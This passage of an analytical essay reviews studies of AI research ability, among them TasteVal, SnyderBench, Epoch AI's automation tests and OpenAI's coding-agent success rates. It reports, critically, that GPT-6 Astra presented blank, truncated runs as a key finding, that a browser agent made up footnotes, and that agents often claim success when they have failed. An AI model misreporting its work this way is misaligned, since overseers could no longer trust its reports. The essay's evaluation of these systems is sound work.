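They also had a model propose hundreds of other features that might influence the system, such as mathematical complexity, and kept the 289 that applied to a reasonable share of the pairs. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. The system therefore favours certain kinds of ideas, particularly complex and specialised ones, but it is usually right even when the winning idea is not the kind it favours.

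### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs

To compare with human judgement, Wen and colleagues chose 45 of the test pairs from five areas of NLP. Five researchers with relevant experience judged the pairs in each area, spending about nine minutes on each pair.

| Who predicted | Correct, of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each area | 27 | 60.0% |
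| Tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

Wen and colleagues picked the best expert in each area by their scores on these same pairs, so 60.0% is an optimistic estimate of a good researcher's accuracy. The system was also scored more strictly than the experts, since it had to judge each pair correctly in both orders while they answered once.

The system predicted seven more pairs correctly than the majority vote, a difference of 15.6 points. If the two sets of errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 10 points, so the result suggests that the system is better but doesn't establish it. There is stronger evidence that the experts knew little about which idea would win. On average, an expert agreed with the group's majority 75.1% of the time, while five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

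Published papers are also an incomplete sample of research ideas, because many failures never appear in print. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their system on 33 pairs, each made up of a new prompting idea and its baseline, from unpublished projects carried out by expert researchers. Language models had proposed some of the ideas and people the others. The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. This is the most realistic test in the study, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. A program that always chose the baseline could also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

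Later work supports the value of training on past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used public leaderboards as its answer key and found that small tuned models matched or beat leading general-purpose ones. Extra reading when forecasting seems less useful. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models proposed small experiments and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set. Their predictions were not measurably better than those the same models made as judges, when they read only the original paper and the written plans and did no background search.

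### How a good forecast saves computing time

Suppose the hypothetical team has 20 possible filters for repeated pages, and testing each one takes 4 hours of computing time. With 40 hours, it can test 10. If it picks them at random, it has a 50% chance of including the best filter. If it can predict results well enough to discard 10 filters with a 20% risk of discarding the best one, its chance rises to 80% with the same computing time.

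Forecasts also show which experiments would teach the most. If the team is 95% sure that a filter will help, testing it gives about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an experiment with two equally likely outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same argument about TasteVal, where a Researcher who can predict a result can spend the 40 hours on experiments with uncertain outcomes.

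They tested this ability separately on 1,173 experiments, which models and people had proposed in 120 runs on four of TasteVal's tasks. The tested model reads the task and the experiment's description, and can look up the run's earlier experiments and their scores. It then predicts the new experiment's validation score.

The tasks use different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide each error by the typical change between scores in the same run:

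scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores.

Suppose the first three filters give arithmetic scores of 60%, 64% and 62%. The changes are 4 and 2 points, an average of 3. If a model predicts 65% for the fourth filter and the result is 66%, its scaled error is 1 point divided by 3, or 0.33. Repeating the last score, 62%, would give an error of 1.33, and repeating the best score so far, 64%, would give 0.67. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each error at 2 so that a few very inaccurate predictions don't dominate, then average the errors within each task and across the tasks.

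| Way of predicting | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Know the true average result in advance | 0.211 |

The simple baselines have errors well below 1 partly because of the cap, and presumably also because scores change less as a run goes on. A model can achieve an average error of 0.6 without understanding the experiment at all.

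The last row is a noise floor, the average error that even a perfect forecaster would have because scores vary between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated it at 0.211 by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds. The real floor is somewhat higher, because the Coder might also turn the same description into different programs, and the repeats did not cover that variation.

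The models' average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2024. It is now about 0.41, halfway between the error of a baseline that repeats the last score and the noise floor. Repeating the best score so far is a better baseline, and the models have closed about 43% of the gap between its error and the noise floor. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap from the last-score baseline by October 2030.

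Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure how well people predict the same scores. A model could also get a fairly low error by always predicting a small improvement on the best score, without being able to tell which of two proposed experiments will do better. Wen and colleagues tested that ability directly, but on finished methods from different researchers instead of the next step in one project.

Predicting whether a discovery will happen is even harder. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, wrote questions about 4,760 advances in eight sciences. On advances that became public after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79.2% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49.1% of the time, while always answering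 no would have been right 57.0% of the time. However, some of these questions would be too hard for anyone, such as one that describes a precise combination of drug effects in mice and asks whether a study would report it by December 2025.

### Choosing a question in political science

There is little direct evidence on whether models can choose a good research problem in AI. SnyderBench, a test by Hall and Myers, scores the choice of question separately from the design of the study, but it covers political science. It also compares models with only one scholar, Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who was one of Hall's advisers.

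Hall and Myers gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Together, the models produced more than 260 usable proposals.

PhD candidates in American politics and AI graders compared the proposals in pairs. One proposal in each pair came from a model, and the other was a condensed version of a highly cited paper by Snyder. The graders did not know which was which, and Hall and Myers chose people who were not very familiar with Snyder's work. For each pair, the graders decided

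- which design would answer its own question more convincingly;
- which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics, assuming that nobody yet knew the answers.

The assumption in the second question matters because Snyder's findings are already known, which would otherwise make those studies seem less useful.

Graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often just compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although the two groups may differ in many other ways. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's designs. These models look for natural experiments, in which some event affects one group and not another for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

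That is impressive progress, but the comparison favours the models in two ways. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists now have better methods for separating cause from coincidence. Snyder also had to find the data and complete the studies, whereas nobody has carried out the models' proposals. A natural experiment can look perfect in a proposal and still fail because the records don't exist or the groups were never comparable. The drop that Si and colleagues measured is also a reason for some caution about wins on unexecuted proposals.

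The models mostly did worse than Snyder at choosing a question, and graders found their questions substantially less valuable. But the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person chose it, in which case no model could win by choosing better. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the graders did not know who had written each proposal. Also, if the graders had no preferences in common, each model would have won about half its comparisons, so the models' losses imply some shared preference, perhaps mostly among the AI graders.

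Baig and colleagues credit the high agreement among researchers in TASTE about which research is worthwhile partly to a stage in which the researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Keeping only strong preferences also makes the answer key more stable, but it removes the close calls that take up much of a research group's time. Nobody has yet carried out the proposals to see whether the experts were right.

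## Tasks taken from research organisations' own work: Epoch AI and OpenAI

TasteVal uses problems written for the test. Research organisations also have a steady supply of real tasks, and staff who can tell whether the results are good enough to use. Epoch AI and OpenAI both published new results on such tasks in November 2026. Epoch tried to get six models to do its employees' work, and found that none did any task to the standard it expects of an employee. OpenAI looked at the tasks its researchers give its agents, and estimated that the agents finished nearly half of those that would take a person two to four hours.

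### A web page that worked and was useless

The Epoch test developed from an experiment that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran in February 2026. His *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks need quick automatic scoring, which limits them to tidy tasks with clear answers. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's expensive benchmark of professional tasks, yet the economic effects of AI were still small. Ho therefore gave up some rigour, picked three real tasks, and asked only whether the result was good enough to use.

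One task was to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working page, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the official model, and some features were missing. In a second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article and revised it after two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments. The article still contained so many small errors that Anson Ho preferred to start from scratch. In the third, OpenAI's browser agent copied an article to the newsletter site Substack and made up the footnotes.

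Claude Code completed the GATE task in the sense that a visitor could open the page and use it, but the page did not meet a professional standard. Epoch could not publish the forecasting tool because its forecasts were wrong, and repairing it would have meant finding the errors in the equations.

By October, Epoch had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Research design is the area closest to the earlier benchmarks, while graphic design has little to do with them, so an average over all five areas is only a rough guide to a model's research ability.

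### A pass mark of 100%

Epoch graded the work by hand, using the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of these criteria that its work met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a task would be fine to automate only at a score of 100%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November test. Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in a few weeks and OpenAI's did not improve.

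The two November models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not predict the gap between them. The size of that gap is uncertain because there are only 11 tasks. If the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points.

A model can average 82% and still fail every task. Suppose each task has 20 criteria, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 on about 2% of tasks, and would fail all 11 tasks in a set of 11 about four times in five. To pass half the tasks, it would have to meet each criterion nearly 97% of the time. Real faults tend to cluster, which would allow a few more perfect results, but a model can still improve a lot on this test before it passes any task.

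The standard is also strict. Hong and colleagues count a task as failed because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. But people's drafts are often revised, and Anson Ho mentions usually getting lots of helpful comments on an article. A model that had one attempt and no comments was in a harder position than most employees.

Another reason no model passed any task is that Epoch removes tasks that models can do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test meant to track what models still can't do, but it means the zero passes cover only the remaining tasks, not everything Epoch's staff do.

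In November, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Most people would consider that work useful, but it fell short of what Epoch expects from its own staff. The same analysis can therefore be judged differently depending on whose work it is meant to replace.

### Blank answers reported as a discovery

In the research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to human work that was better.

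In a pilot experiment from the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models but set the limit on how much text they could generate too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions, reaches the length limit on 22 and answers 60 of the other 78 correctly. Its reported accuracy is 60%, but its accuracy on the questions it finished is 77%. Another model that gives shorter answers, finishes all 100 and gets 65 right would score higher, although it may well be worse. Anyone who read a few of the blank answers would have raised the limit and rerun the test. Fable 5.1 also did too little checking in TasteVal, where it rarely repeated an experiment to confirm that a gain was real.

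Reusing ideas is a fault only if a task calls for new ones, and the experts in TasteVal didn't invent any methods either. The more practical weakness is that models in the October round could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could act on. This fits the results of Si and colleagues, whose reviewers liked the AI ideas at first, but less so after other researchers had carried them out.

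Models' preference for their own output may be the hardest of these faults to fix, because it undermines self-correction. In October, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a chart too crowded to get its point across. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one. If a model would choose the crowded chart over the designer's, asking it to revise its own work is unlikely to produce the simple one.

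### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI did not need to write any tasks, because its researchers give agents work all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", contains the November estimates. The company had outlined its method for judging success in September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The view inside OpenAI":

1. Collect the sessions in which members of the research organisation used coding agents.
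2. Estimate how long a person would have taken over each task, and group the tasks by that time.
3. Have an "agentic classifier", an AI system, decide whether the agent succeeded.
4. Leave out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, and leave out of the trend any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The people who need the work choose the tasks, but an AI system judges whether the agent succeeded. The September report uses "researcher" broadly to mean anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

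Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate. It is easy to tell whether an agent repaired a broken program, but often hard to tell whether it chose a sensible comparison. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents succeed on 46% of those. If they succeeded on only 20% of the 30 unclear ones, the rate for all 100 would be about 38%.

In the November figures, a task counts as completed unaided if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in, though a person still had to decide that the task was worth doing and describe it. The September success rates also counted tasks on which a person had intervened, which happened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded on 50% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 25% unaided. The two reports' figures therefore can't be joined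 into a single trend.

The distinction also affects OpenAI's claim in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition includes human direction, and in October OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided.

### Better agents or better delegation?

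| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the tasks changed between March and October, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success varies greatly with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

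If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and agents got no better at either, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%. OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown most since January, so such a shift probably explains part of the increase.

A changing mix of tasks can also hide progress. As agents improve, people give them harder work, and the September report describes a move towards higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they take removes some of this effect, but tasks that each take three hours can still differ greatly in difficulty. The success rate more than doubled for the longer tasks and exactly doubled for the shorter ones, which would be surprising if the agents had hardly improved. It is still unclear how much of the gain is due to the agents and how much to the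 people who use them.

The success rate fell from 46% on the shorter tasks to 35% on the longer ones. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate, and the drop would have been larger, from 46% to 21%. Researchers may hand over long tasks only when they are fairly routine, or most failures may depend on the kind of work rather than its length.

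The 79% for monitoring may be less impressive than it sounds, because nothing may go wrong in a training run most of the time, and an agent that reported no problem would then be right. Whether that counts as a success depends on how the classifier treats uneventful runs. An agent that writes serving code can't succeed as easily, because the code has to work with the rest of the system and run fast enough.

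### Two pass marks for the same work

Much of the contrast between "none" and "nearly half" could come from the pass mark. Take again a model that meets each of 20 criteria 82% of the time. Suppose 4 of these are essential, such as a program that runs and gives the right output, and the rest concern clarity, style and completeness. The model would meet all 4 essential criteria on 45% of tasks and all 20 on 2%. Graders would therefore report that nearly half the tasks were complete if they only wanted the job done, but almost none if they wanted to publish the results unchanged.

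Task selection widens the gap between the two organisations' results. OpenAI's researchers presumably delegate work when they think an agent has a reasonable chance of completing it. The 46% success rate therefore applies only to delegated tasks of a certain length, and the successes may be a much smaller share of all research work. Epoch selects tasks from its staff's own work and removes those that models have mastered.

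The tasks also require different skills. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the stages of research in Epoch AI's list of tasks, and high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of that output in August. Its agents mostly do execution work: writing code, fixing infrastructure and monitoring experiments. Epoch's set includes designing and interpreting experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short where a task needed broader judgement. Opus 5.5 outperformed experts at experiment design in TasteVal, but it received a score after every attempt that showed whether it was getting closer.

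OpenAI's staff make a similar distinction. The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are impressions from one company's staff, but they suggest that the division between human judgement and machine execution is already less clear than it was one model earlier.

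An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. With a success rate of 46%, the expected time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours,

a saving of nearly an hour. Delegation saves time here whenever the success rate is above 0.5/3, or 17%. If checking takes two hours, as it might for an experiment plan or an article, the success rate has to exceed 67%. Anson Ho's article was worse still, because the time spent on forty comments produced nothing usable.

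This may be why OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily despite the failures. By October, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. According to the September report, attendance had fallen at the regular sessions that several teams held to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments, and one team had stopped holding them, which is another sign that the agents help. But their output also needs checking, and if every eight hours of agent work needed one hour of a person's attention, a researcher would spend 5.7 hours a day on it.

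### Private sessions and house standards

Nobody outside OpenAI can read the sessions behind the 46%, see how the company estimated the human times or test the classifier on known cases. The classifier's errors could matter a lot. If agents really succeeded on 40% of tasks, and the classifier accepted 95% of the successes and 15% of the failures, the measured rate would be

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 47%.

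Agents often report success when they have failed, so a classifier that relied on their reports would count some failures as successes. OpenAI could largely settle how accurate its classifier is by having researchers judge a random sample of the tasks they had delegated and publishing how often the classifier agreed with them.

Epoch's results are easier to dispute, because anyone can compare the crowded chart with the designer's and decide whether Epoch is right. But the rubric reflects one small organisation's expectations, including its taste in graphics and prose, and another employer might have accepted some of the rejected work. The graders were also judging possible replacements for themselves and their colleagues, which could have made them harsh, although they know better than any outsider what the work has to do.

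Other companies' figures don't provide a direct check, because the definitions differ. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, a looser requirement than finishing it unaided. But the figure is a share of the company's research and development work, weighted by human working time, and not just of the tasks someone chose to delegate. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

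METR, unlike most outsiders, has examined evidence from inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled experiment, though, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because Anthropic redacted it.
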